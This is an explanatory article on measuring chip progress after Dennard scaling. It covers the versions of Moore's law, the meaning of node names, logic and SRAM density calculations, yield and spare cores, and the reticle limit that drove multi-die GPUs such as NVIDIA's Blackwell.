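# How hardware progress is measured: transistor density, die size, power and performance after Dennard scaling

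## What chips are made of and what Moore's law counted

Hardware progress is the improvement of computer chips from one generation to the next. Manufacturers and forecasters report it in several measures: the number of transistors per square millimetre of silicon, the area of the silicon, the power it draws, the operations it completes per second, and performance per dollar. Until about 2005 most of these improved together, because smaller transistors were also faster and fitting more of them into a square millimetre did not increase the heat it gave off, a relation engineers call Dennard scaling. Since then the measures have improved at different rates. A new chip can be faster than its predecessor because its transistors are denser, but also because it is larger, draws more power, has a better design or computes with numbers that have fewer bits.

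The best-known statement about hardware progress is Moore's law. In its original form it concerned only the number of components on a chip.

### From transistor to package

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others, the source and the drain. If "on" stands for 1 and "off" for 0, a few connected transistors can perform a logical operation. Such a circuit is called a logic gate, which is different from a transistor's gate. The common NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and it takes four transistors, as Samuel K. Moore notes in *The Node Is Nonsense*. NAND gates alone can implement any logical function. Adders, multipliers and whole processors are large arrangements of logic gates and memory cells.

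A clock signal synchronizes these parts by rising and falling at a fixed rate, billions of times a second in a modern processor. At each tick, the memory cells between blocks of logic take in new values, and the gates have until the next tick to settle on their results. The slowest chain of gates therefore limits the clock rate, and faster transistors allow a faster clock.

Manufacturers make chips on a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon on which they print the same circuit many times. They then saw the wafer into rectangles called dies. In *Keynote Transcript* (1997), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, showed his audience a wafer of 265 Pentium processors, each with more than five million transistors. The saw ran along lines 120 micrometres wide, about the thickness of a coarse hair, and metal pads at the edge of each die connected it to its package.

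The package is the assembly that a customer buys and mounts on a circuit board. It may hold one die or several. Samuel Moore describes the package of Intel's Stratix 10, a chip whose logic the customer can reconfigure, as holding a processor die surrounded by smaller dies, two of them memory. A transistor count "per chip" can therefore refer to one die or to everything in the package, and the second number can be several times the first.

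Chips also differ in what their transistors do. A central processing unit (CPU) runs any program and is designed to finish each sequence of instructions quickly. A graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a circuit for drawing images, where the same operation applies independently to millions of pixels; a course at Tampere University (2026) traces how makers then opened it to general programming. According to the chip company NVIDIA's *Introduction* to programming its chips, a GPU devotes more of its transistors to processing data, while a CPU devotes more to storing data close at hand and controlling the flow of the program. The GPU is slower on any single sequence of instructions but much faster on thousands at once. An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. GPUs now do much of this work, and other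 accelerators are even more specialised for it. Two dies with equal transistor counts can therefore differ greatly in speed on the same task.

### The 1965 forecast

The number of transistors on a die is the product of two quantities:

transistor count = density × area

A die of 100 square millimetres with 100 million transistors per square millimetre holds ten billion transistors. A die with twice the area and half the density holds the same number, so the two can't be told apart by transistor count alone.

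Moore (1965) made the same calculation in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, the article that gave rise to Moore's law. He was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, and the trade magazine *Electronics* had asked him to predict the next ten years of the components industry. He estimated that existing methods could place 500 components along an inch of silicon, or a quarter of a million in a square inch. At that density, a circuit of 65,000 components would need only about a quarter of a square inch.

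Moore's main argument concerned cost. Integrated circuits, which combine many components on one piece of silicon, were expensive in 1965. Their buyers were mostly military, and many engineers doubted that the circuits would ever be cheap. Manufacturers made individual transistors with a yield (the share that work) of 10 to 20 percent. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that critics put the chance of an eight-transistor circuit working at 0.2 to the eighth power, or about three in a million. This calculation wrongly assumes that each transistor fails independently. Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that defects occur at particular spots on the wafer, so one flaw can ruin two neighbouring transistors together. Eight transistors packed side by side therefore run roughly the same risk as one.

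Yield still falls as a circuit grows, and Moore built his forecast on this. In simplified form,

cost per component = cost of making the circuit / (number of components × yield)

Adding components to a chip at first lowers the cost of each, because they share one piece of silicon and one package. Beyond some number, falling yield outweighs the saving and the cost per component rises again. Moore's forecast was about the number of components at which that cost is lowest. He put it at about 50 in 1965 and expected about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. The number had roughly doubled each year, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years.

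The round figures do not quite agree. Tom Halfhill pointed out in Microprocessor Report (2004) that 50 components in 1965, doubling yearly, become 1,600 by 1970 and 51,200 by 1975. The 65,000 comes from Moore's graph, which started with a single transistor in 1959 and reaches 65,536 after sixteen doublings. Moore counted resistors, diodes and capacitors as well as transistors. Transistors later came to dominate, and the transistor count replaced the component count as the usual measure.

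### The 1975 revision

Ten years later, Moore revisited the forecast at an engineering conference in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). The most complex chip on his chart was a memory with about 32,000 components, half the number predicted. To explain the growth, he took the total to be the 65,000-fold increase that yearly doubling implied for 1959 to 1975 and split it into three factors.

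Dies had grown because manufacturers had reduced the number of defects per unit of area and could make larger circuits at a tolerable yield. Printed lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 micrometres in 1975, and density rises with the inverse square of line width. Larger dies and finer lines together accounted for a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less silicon on wiring and barriers between components.

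Since the factors multiply, the way to compare them is to count the doublings in each:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverer design | 100 | 6.6 | 42% |
| All three | about 65,000 | 16 | 100% |

Cleverness was the largest of the three factors and the only one Moore had not measured. He calculated it by dividing the total by the other two, so it absorbed any error in the total. Had he used the actual chip's 32,000 components, it would have been about 50. Moore himself treated the split as rough. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he said that larger dies and finer lines had really supplied "more like 60 percent" of the progress, and that he had called it half because the data did not support more precision.

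The split mattered because one source of growth, cleverness, was nearly exhausted. The memory on the chart was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores information as packets of charge in cells that lie directly against each other. This layout left almost no waste space to remove, so Moore expected cleverness to raise the count by at most another factor of four. After that, only die area and line width would drive growth, and he expected the count to double about every two years by the end of the decade.

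Growth slowed immediately. Moore had expected it to slow later because he knew Intel was developing larger CCD memories, but stray radiation from the packaging material erased their contents and Intel never sold them. His figures also implied a slightly faster rate than the one he announced. A 640-fold increase over 16 years is a doubling about every 21 months, and Moore found in 1995 that the industry had stayed close to that rate.

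Both papers tracked the leading edge of the industry. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, noticed that the 1975 chart has no chips between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in a later paper that he had plotted only chips near the limit of the complexity that manufacturing allowed, and few products of those years came close. A chart of typical chips would have looked much less regular.

### Four claims under one name

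Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, coined the term "Moore's law" some years after the first article. By 1995, Moore remarked, people were applying it to almost anything in the industry that forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The four common versions describe different quantities.

The version of Moore's law closest to the original is about the number of transistors on a chip, although it usually leaves out the condition of minimum cost. A second version is about density. *AI Chips*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, uses this version when it describes a slowing Moore's law as a longer time to double transistor density. The two versions agree only while die area stays fixed. If customers do not want more transistors, density can rise while the count stays the same. IEEE Spectrum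 describes a shift in the 1990s from "scaling up", which put more components on each chip, to "scaling down", which made a chip smaller and cheaper even if its count did not change.

The third version is about the cost of a transistor. Moore leaned towards it, writing in 2006 that his law "is really about economics". But the economist Kenneth Flamm observes that forecasting costs from transistor counts requires further assumptions. The main one concerns the price of silicon per unit area. Moore said this had been around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. If that price stays constant, doubling the density halves the cost per transistor, and the second and third versions are interchangeable. If the price rises as fast as density, transistors get no cheaper. The magazine Asterisk, using estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reported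 in 2023 that cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011, which would mean this version of the law had ended, even though the number per chip kept rising.

The fourth version is that performance doubles every 18 months. Moore said in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997) that "I never said 18 months", and in Engineer Live (2005) he credited it to his Intel colleague Dave House. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Moore's law*, House had combined the growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the increase in their speed. The result depends on both trends continuing. Performance can also rise while the transistor count stays the same. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and Mollick cites improved models with the same number of transistors that reached 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991.

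None of the four is a law of nature, and the trends held partly because companies aimed to meet them. Moore recounts that chip makers introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years until they recognised the pattern, then moved to every two years to get ahead of their competitors.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources report growth as a percentage per year and others as a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting value after *t* years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

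doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the other direction, a doubling time of *T* years means yearly growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1. For a doubling time of two years this is the square root of 2, minus 1, or 41 percent a year. It is easy to guess 50 percent, but that ignores compounding.

Small differences in the doubling time become very large over decades. Halfhill started each common version of the law from 50 transistors in 1965 and ran it forward to 2004:

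| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Transistors projected for 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 37 million |

Intel's largest processor that year had 592 million transistors and cost more than $4,000. Its mainstream Pentium 4 had 125 million. Both counts fall between the 18-month and 24-month projections, and Halfhill judged the 24-month version the most accurate of the three.

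Published growth rates also need checking because they may be continuous rather than compounded yearly. Mollick calculated from 43 memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s that density had grown 31 percent a year and doubled about every 26 months. At 31 percent compounded yearly, doubling would take 31 months. The two figures roughly agree if 31 percent is a continuous rate, meaning that density is proportional to e^(0.31*t*), with *t* in years. Density then doubles in ln 2 / 0.31 years, or about 27 months, and rises 36 percent each year.

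## Transistor density and why node names do not measure it

Transistor density, one of the two factors in a transistor count, depends mainly on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make the chip. Companies sell each node under a label that looks like a length, such as "5nm", "N2" or "18A". Smaller labels generally go with denser chips, but they do not correspond to any particular dimension of the transistor, and they exaggerate the progress from one node to the next. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips that other firms design, plans to follow N2 with a node called A14, where 14 stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. If the labels were lengths, density would double between these nodes, but TSMC expects it to rise by about 20 percent.

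### When node names were lengths

Until the mid-1990s, a node's name gave both the gate length and half the metal pitch, which happened to be about equal. The gate length is the distance between a transistor's source and drain, and the metal pitch is the width of a wire plus the gap between it and the next wire. Each generation cut both dimensions by about 30 percent. This reduced a transistor's area by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many transistors fitted into the same space.

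Chip makers then began to shorten the gate faster than they narrowed the wires, because a shorter gate makes a faster transistor. Samuel Moore gives the example of the "130nm" node, whose gates were only 70 nanometres long. Later the gate almost stopped shrinking, and it became longer than the length in the node's name. Intel's "22nm" node of 2011 had gates 26 nanometres long and a metal half-pitch of 40 nanometres. It also introduced the FinFET, a transistor whose current flows through upright fins of silicon with the gate wrapped around them. Those fins were 8 nanometres wide. According to IEEE Spectrum, gates at the "7nm" node were about 15 nanometres long.

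Companies still multiplied the name by about 0.7 at each generation, which produced the series 90, 65, 45 and 32. The names kept some meaning as long as each step doubled the density. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess* (2017), Mark Bohr, Intel's director of process architecture, complained that some companies had stopped following this rule and moved to the next name even when density had barely risen. He wanted every chip maker to publish a density figure calculated in the same way.

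### How pitch and cell height determine density

Designers build logic out of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of small circuits such as a NAND gate. The cells stand side by side in rows of equal height. Three dimensions determine how much area they take up:

- The contacted gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, including room for an electrical contact between them. A cell's width is a whole number of gate pitches.
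- The metal pitch, introduced above, matters most in the lowest layers of wiring, where wires run along the row and connect the transistors.
- The cell height is the height of the row. It has to leave room for several parallel wires, so it is roughly the number of wires multiplied by their pitch.

On N5, the node TSMC sells as "5nm", a cell is 210 nanometres high (six wires at a pitch of 35 nanometres), and the gate pitch is 51 nanometres. The semiconductor newsletter Angstronomics measured the cell height and gate pitch on microscope images of an Apple processor.

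Bohr's formula turns such dimensions into a logic density using two common cells, one very small and one large. The small cell is a two-input NAND gate (NAND2). The large one is a scan flip-flop, a memory cell that stores a new value at each clock tick and has extra circuitry for testing.

logic density = 0.6 × (NAND2 transistors / NAND2 area) + 0.4 × (scan flip-flop transistors / scan flip-flop area)

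The weights reflect the mix of small and large cells in typical designs. Angstronomics takes the NAND gate to be 3 gate pitches wide and the flip-flop, with 32 transistors, to be 19. For N5 this gives:

| | NAND2 | Scan flip-flop |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 4 | 32 |
| Width | 3 × 51 = 153 nm | 19 × 51 = 969 nm |
| Area at a height of 210 nm | 0.0321 µm² | 0.2035 µm² |
| Transistors per µm² | 124.5 | 157.3 |

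One transistor per square micrometre equals one million per square millimetre, so the units need no further conversion. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 124.5 + 0.4 × 157.3, or 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²).

A simpler measure, gate pitch multiplied by metal pitch, misses improvements in cell design. These can be large, as in the step from TSMC's N7 ("7nm") to N5. N7 had a gate pitch of 57 nanometres and a cell height of 240 nanometres, and each cell needed an extra gate pitch of width to separate it from its neighbours. The formula gives 90.6 MTr/mm² for N7, so N5 is 1.52 times as dense. The smaller gate pitch and cell height account for a factor of 1.28. The remaining factor of 1.19, about two fifths of the gain when counted in doublings, came from the narrower separation between cells.

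The formula also makes nodes from different companies comparable. WikiChip, a reference site on chips, lists Intel's "10nm" node at 100.8 MTr/mm², which is denser than TSMC's "7nm". Bohr therefore had a commercial reason to promote the measure, though the calculation is simple enough for outsiders to check. The formula's main weakness is that it assumes the silicon is completely covered with the densest cells available. Real chips leave gaps around hot areas and contain other kinds of circuit.

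### The dispute over TSMC's N5

The usual alternative is chip-average density, which is a finished chip's transistor count divided by its die area and can be calculated without a microscope. For N5, the two measures at first seemed to give very different results.

TSMC had published no dimensions for the node, only a claim that its logic was about 1.8 times as dense as N7's. Analysts multiplied this by the known density of N7 and credited N5 with about 171 MTr/mm². Apple's A14 processor, the first N5 chip and unrelated to TSMC's later A14 node, came out in 2020 with 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres:

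11,800 million transistors / 88 mm² = 134 MTr/mm²

This is 78 percent of 171, whereas Apple's earlier chips had reached more than 90 percent of the theoretical density of their nodes. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* (2020) blamed SRAM, the fast memory built on the processor die, because it had become only 1.35 times as dense. The explanation is plausible, as a calculation for a chip of several parts shows:

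whole-chip gain = 1 / (sum over the parts of: share of area / density gain)

SemiAnalysis cites a typical phone processor with 60 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 10 percent analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages. If those are shares of area and the analog part does not shrink, density rises by a factor of 1 / (0.6/1.8 + 0.3/1.35 + 0.1/1), or 1.53. Apple's actual density gain over its previous chip was a factor of 1.49.

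Angstronomics argued instead that the figure of 171 was wrong. With the measured logic density of 137.6, Apple's chip reaches 97 percent, in line with its predecessors. TSMC had calculated its 1.8 by laying out a complete processor core, Arm's Cortex-A72, on both nodes and comparing the areas, rather than from cell dimensions. Designers can make the same core small and slow or large and fast, so the ratio depends on which two versions TSMC compares.

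Apple's chip average is consistent with both accounts, but the microscope measurements rule out 171 million transistors per square millimetre as the logic density by Bohr's formula. TSMC's ratio may still have been right for the core it tested, because a full layout also benefits from better wiring, which the formula leaves out. The mistake was to multiply that ratio by a density obtained with a different method.

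The close match between 134 and 137.6 is partly luck. SRAM is denser than logic and raises a chip's average, while analog circuits and gaps lower it. Bohr considered the average meaningless as a measure of a node because it changes with the amount of memory and the speed the designers want. N5 also offers cells for faster circuits, with three fins per transistor instead of two. These cells have a logic density of only 92.3 MTr/mm², which Angstronomics notes is close to the chip-average density of NVIDIA's H100, a large GPU for AI. A chip made on an advanced node can therefore have a low average density because it was designed for speed.

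### SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, and a processor contains large, regular arrays of them. On N5 the densest cell covers 0.021 square micrometres, which is equivalent to 286 MTr/mm², twice the density of the node's logic. If the formula included SRAM, a chip with more memory would appear to come from a better node. Bohr therefore proposed reporting the area of the SRAM cell separately.

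The separate figure has become important because the cell has barely shrunk since N5. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's N3E, its main "3nm" node, used a cell of exactly the same size. The cell of the original version of "3nm" was only 5 percent smaller. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) again gives 0.021 square micrometres for N2. Memory density has risen a little all the same, as figures in Hardwareluxx's *TSMC nennt Details zu A14-Fertigung im Vergleich zu N2P* show:

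| TSMC node | SRAM cell area | Gain in array density over the node above |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | 0.021 µm² | |
| N3E | 0.021 µm² | 6% |
| N2 | 0.021 µm² | 11% |
| A14 (planned for 2028) | below 0.017 µm² | 28% |

An array can become denser while its cells stay the same size because it also contains circuits that select, read and write the cells. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, calculates that cells covered about two thirds of an array on N7 and the supporting circuits the rest. On N3E and N2, TSMC made the supporting circuits smaller. TSMC gives its target cell area for A14 in a conference paper, which IT之家's *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (2026) summarises. If TSMC meets that target, the cell will shrink substantially for the first time in about eight years.

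Logic kept shrinking during those years partly because engineers redesigned its cells. TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* points out that these redesigns do not help SRAM.

WikiChip Fuse worked out the effect on a whole chip with an imaginary design of ten billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM and the rest in logic:

| Node | Logic area | SRAM area | Total | SRAM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
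| N16 | 210 mm² | 45 mm² | 255 mm² | 18% |
| N5 | 43 mm² | 13 mm² | 56 mm² | 22% |
| N3E | 31 mm² | 13 mm² | 44 mm² | 29% |

In the last step, logic became 1.38 times as dense, but the whole chip became only 1.27 times as dense. SRAM's share of the area also grew, so the next improvement in logic would have even less effect on the chip's overall density. Designers can use less on-die memory or move some of it to a second die stacked on the first. Chips that keep most of their data in SRAM, as some AI accelerators do, benefit least from denser logic.

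### The LMC metric

In 2020 two groups proposed replacements for node names. Paolo Gargini, who chaired an industry roadmap for the engineering association IEEE, suggested stating the gate pitch, the metal pitch and the number of tiers of transistors. Under his scheme, the coming "5nm" node would have been called G48M36T1.

The other proposal, the LMC metric, is broader and lists the number of logic transistors (L), main memory cells (M) and connections between the two (C) per square millimetre. Its originators included H.-S. Philip Wong, a Stanford professor who was also a vice president at TSMC, and the three Berkeley engineers credited with the FinFET. Main memory is usually DRAM, which sits on separate chips. The paper rated the leading technology of 2020 at [38M, 383M, 12K], meaning 38 million logic transistors, 383 million memory cells and 12,000 connections.

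The second and third numbers cover main memory and its connections to the processor, which Bohr's formula leaves out. A processor often waits for data from main memory, and denser logic does not shorten the wait. More connections help, and their density has jumped with each new way of packaging chips. The first number includes every tier of transistors above a square millimetre, so stacking raises it. All three numbers rise with progress and have no obvious end point. This mattered to Wong's group because they believed node names falling towards zero were discouraging students from entering the field.

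The group did not specify how to measure logic density, the most familiar element of LMC. Samuel Moore's later article gives the best available combination as [260M, 200M, 12K], which is nearly seven times the paper's figure for logic and about half its figure for memory. The highest logic figure he found in the literature came from an array of SRAM, which is much denser than ordinary logic. Without an agreed method, two companies could publish L values that could not be compared.

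Manufacturers raised other objections. Intel's chief technology officer, Michael Mayberry, argued that customers also care about performance, power and cost, which density does not measure. He still preferred an agreed metric, even an imperfect one, to node names. A senior vice president at GlobalFoundries, which had stopped developing its "7nm" process in 2018, saw little need for a new metric when so few companies still made the most advanced chips.

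The industry did not adopt LMC. When TSMC (2026) announced its new nodes in April, it gave their names, dates and percentage gains over earlier nodes. It came closest to the third LMC number when it said that stacked A14 dies would have 1.8 times the connection density of stacked N2 dies, but it gave no absolute figure there either.

### The pace from N2 to A13

TSMC's percentages are still enough to calculate a rate of progress. The company reports gains for logic alone and for a mixed chip, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) describes as 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog.

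| Node | Compared with | Logic density | Mixed-chip density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | up to 1.2× | 1.15× | late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | not given | 1.07–1.10× | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 1.02–1.03× | not given | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.23× | 1.2× | second half of 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06× | not given | 2029 |

The table mixes large steps with small ones. N2P and N2U are improved versions of N2, and A16 is essentially N2P with a different way of supplying power. A13 is A14 with every dimension printed about 3 percent smaller, which saves 6 percent of the area. TSMC now introduces new names more often than new generations. It intends to offer a new node for phones and personal computers every year and one for AI and other data-centre chips every two years.

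A14 is the next full generation after N2 and comes about three years later. For growth by a factor *r* over *t* years, the doubling time is *t* × ln 2 / ln *r*. Logic density grows by a factor of 1.23 from N2 to A14, so its doubling time is 3 × 0.693 / ln 1.23, or 10.0 years. For the mixed chip, with *r* = 1.2, it is 11.4 years. Density therefore grows by 6 to 7 percent a year, compared with 41 percent when it doubles every two years. Logic on A13 should be 1.30 times as dense as on N2, about four years after it, which also gives a doubling time of more than ten years. By WikiChip's figures, Intel's move from "22nm" in 2012 to "14nm" in 2014 raised logic density from 16.5 to 44.7 MTr/mm², a factor of 2.7 in two years.

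The estimate for A14 could be too optimistic. TSMC has yet to manufacture the node in volume, and its claim for N5 exceeded what the measured cells showed. The A14 estimate also depends on SRAM shrinking again. With density gains of 1.23× for logic, 1.28× for SRAM and none for analog, the gain for a mixed chip is 1.19×, which matches TSMC's figure. Without the SRAM gain, it would be only 1.10×. Chip makers can still put more transistors into a product by enlarging the package, but that does not change the density.

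### Intel 18A and Samsung SF2

Intel and Samsung are the only other companies that make chips at this level, and comparing them with TSMC requires absolute densities. Jones, an analyst at TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, complained that TSMC's paper on N2 contained no pitches and no SRAM cell size. His firm had measured N3E and multiplied the result by TSMC's claimed improvement. For Intel's 18A it had to estimate the pitches. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) passes on a rival set of estimates, and the two sets are far apart:

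| Node | TechInsights | Figures reported by TrendForce |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | 313 MTr/mm² | 236 MTr/mm² |
| Intel 18A | 238 MTr/mm² | 184 MTr/mm² |
| Samsung SF2 | 231 MTr/mm² | not given |

The two sets of estimates differ by a third on N2's density, but both put it about 30 percent ahead of 18A, so the ranking is more trustworthy than either number. The disagreement also affects estimates of how fast logic density grew from N5 in 2020 to N2 in late 2025. The higher estimate implies a doubling time of less than five years, and the lower one implies about seven.

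The figures cover only each company's densest cells. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* notes that fast processors use a mixture of cells, so the difference between finished chips may be smaller. Both companies have reported the same SRAM density, 38.1 megabits per square millimetre. TechInsights also expects 18A to be the faster node. It based this estimate on a comparison of the companies' older chips, to which it applied the speed gains each company has announced for its later nodes.

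### Density without finer pitches

Gate pitch has fallen only from 57 nanometres on N7 to 51 on N5 and a reported 45 on N2. Much of the recent gain in density has come from laying out circuits more efficiently at the same pitches.

One method is to redesign the cell. A transistor with fewer fins needs less height, so TSMC went from cells with three fins to cells with two, and on N3E to rows that alternate between two fins and one. Each remaining fin must then carry more current, or the circuit slows down. Intel shortened the cells of its "Intel 4" node by narrowing the gap between the two types of transistor in each cell. Its three-fin cells are 240 nanometres high, compared with 280 for those of N5, even though Intel's wires are further apart. Angstronomics expects the lowest layers of wiring to limit this approach. Every transistor still needs its connections, and thinner wires have more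 resistance. Redesigning a node already in production brings less, as the 2 to 3 percent gain for N2U suggests.

Backside power delivery also raises density, by moving the power wires to the underside of the silicon. These wires normally share the layers above the transistors with the signal wires, so moving them leaves more room for signals and lets designers pack the circuits more tightly. A16 does this with the same generation of transistors as N2P, and TSMC credits it with up to 10 percent more density on a mixed chip, half the gain of the whole step from N2 to A14. Part of this gain comes from fitting cells closer together, so a formula based only on the area of two cells may miss it. Intel's 18A already has backside power. According to Jones, customers who make data-centre chips want it, while phone makers object to the cost, and TSMC will offer A14 without it first.

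Stacking transistors would increase density more than either method. Logic cells contain two complementary types of transistor that now lie side by side, and several companies are trying to build one on top of the other. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) describes a stacked device from Samsung with a gate pitch of 42 nanometres. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* reports that IBM has announced a stacked design, for a node it calls "0.7nm", with 666 MTr/mm², more than twice the highest estimate for N2.

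## Die size, the reticle limit and chips built from several dies

A larger die holds more transistors even if the transistors themselves have not improved. NVIDIA's P100, a 2016 data-centre GPU, had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, according to Wikipedia's *Hopper (microarchitecture)*. Its 2017 successor, the V100, had 21.1 billion on 815 square millimetres. The transistor count rose by 38 percent and the area by 34 percent, so density rose by only 3 percent. In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues found that the largest GPU dies had been growing for years and that denser transistors alone would not have kept up with Moore's law.

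### Yield and area

The extra area costs more than its share of the wafer, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose that defects fall at random on the wafer, with an average of *D* per unit of area. A die of area *A* then has *D* × *A* defects on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent random events, gives the chance that it has none:

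yield ≈ e^(−*D* × *A*)

The table applies the formula to a small die and to one the size of NVIDIA's H100, at three illustrative defect densities:

| Defects per cm² | Yield at 100 mm² | Yield at 814 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |

A standard 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 707 small dies or 87 large ones. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 640 of the small dies and 38 of the large ones work. A working large die therefore costs about 17 times as much as a small one but holds only 8 times as many transistors. The actual cost ratio is slightly higher, because large rectangular dies leave more unused area around the wafer's round edge.

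New nodes usually start with more defects, which lower the yield of large dies most. This is one reason phone processors, such as Apple's 88-square-millimetre A14, are often the first chips made on a new node. The formula underestimates the yield of large dies, because real defects tend to cluster. When several land on the same die, more of the other dies have none.

### Spare cores

A defect does not always ruin the die. A GPU consists largely of copies of one block, and the manufacturer can switch off a faulty copy and sell the die with the others working.

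The H100 is an example. Its die, the GH100, has 144 blocks called streaming multiprocessors, each with 128 cores for 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), or 18,432 cores in all. No version of the H100 in the specifications that NVIDIA (2022) published uses all of them:

| | Blocks | FP32 cores | Share of the die's cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete GH100 die | 144 | 18,432 | 100% |
| H100 SXM5 | 132 | 16,896 | 92% |
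| H100 PCIe | 114 | 14,592 | 79% |

A die with up to 12 faulty blocks can thus become the faster SXM5 version, and one with up to 30 can become the PCIe version. The die groups its blocks into eight clusters, and NVIDIA lists the PCIe version with "7 or 8" clusters, so a die can lose a whole cluster and still be sold. Both versions use only 50 of the die's 60 megabytes of shared cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers. Some disabled parts may work, since switching them off also saves power and fills orders for the cheaper model.

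With spares, only defects in the unprotected part of the die are fatal, and the formula becomes

yield ≈ e^(−*D* × unprotected area)

If spares covered three quarters of the GH100's area, the unprotected area would be about 204 square millimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield would rise from 44 to 82 percent. The spares would almost never run out, because the average die would have fewer than one defect.

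Published transistor counts and die areas can also include spare cores that are switched off. NVIDIA's figure of 80 billion transistors is for the complete GH100, including the parts it switches off. The PCIe version has the same transistor count and die area as the SXM5 version but 14 percent fewer working cores.

### The reticle limit

Yield makes large dies expensive, but lithography sets a firm limit on their size. A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, also called a reticle, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the image and project it onto a small rectangle of the wafer called the exposure field. The machine then moves the wafer and exposes the next field. An ordinary die has to fit inside one field.

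The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of them. Slides from ASML (2017) show how the size of the mask determines the reticle limit. The pattern on the mask measures 104 by 132 millimetres, and the optics shrink it by a factor of four in each direction. The exposure field is therefore 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres.

ASML's newest machines print finer lines but have a smaller field. Their optics have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55 instead of 0.33, which means they gather light from a wider range of angles. An EUV mask is a mirror made of many thin layers, and it reflects poorly when light strikes it far from the perpendicular. To keep the angles small, the optics shrink the mask's pattern eight times in one direction and four in the other. A mask of the same size then fills a field of only 26 by 16.5 millimetres,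 or 429 square millimetres, about half the area of an H100.

Chip makers can design dies that fit the half field, or print a larger die in two exposures and join the patterns, a method called stitching. ASML reports that Intel offers its customers both options and already uses high-NA machines for some layers of its 18A laptop chips. ASML would rather enlarge the mask, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called a mask twice the size "a no-brainer" (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks*).

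In September 2026 ASML and TSMC started an initiative to replace 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones. The plan is to have a pilot line by 2031 and to be ready for production by 2033 (TSMC, 2026). TSMC expects to use high-NA machines in volume from 2030 (Nellis, *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools*), so any large die with high-NA layers would need stitching for about three years. The larger mask would then only restore the old field and would not allow bigger dies than today's.

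NVIDIA's GPUs reached the limit in 2017. The table combines the figures for the P100 with those that Tirumala and Wong (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, gave for the next four generations and those that NVIDIA published for Rubin:

| GPU | Year | Processor dies | Total die area | Transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1 | 610 mm² | 15.3 billion |
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 815 mm² | 21.1 billion |
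| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 826 mm² | 54 billion |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 814 mm² | 80 billion |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 2 | over 1,600 mm² | 208 billion |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | not given | 336 billion |

NVIDIA's dies filled about 95 percent of the reticle field from the V100 to the H100, so the near quadrupling of the transistor count came from density alone. With Blackwell, NVIDIA put two dies of nearly the maximum size in one package. The package held 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, but each die held only 1.3 times as many.

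### Why split a chip into several dies?

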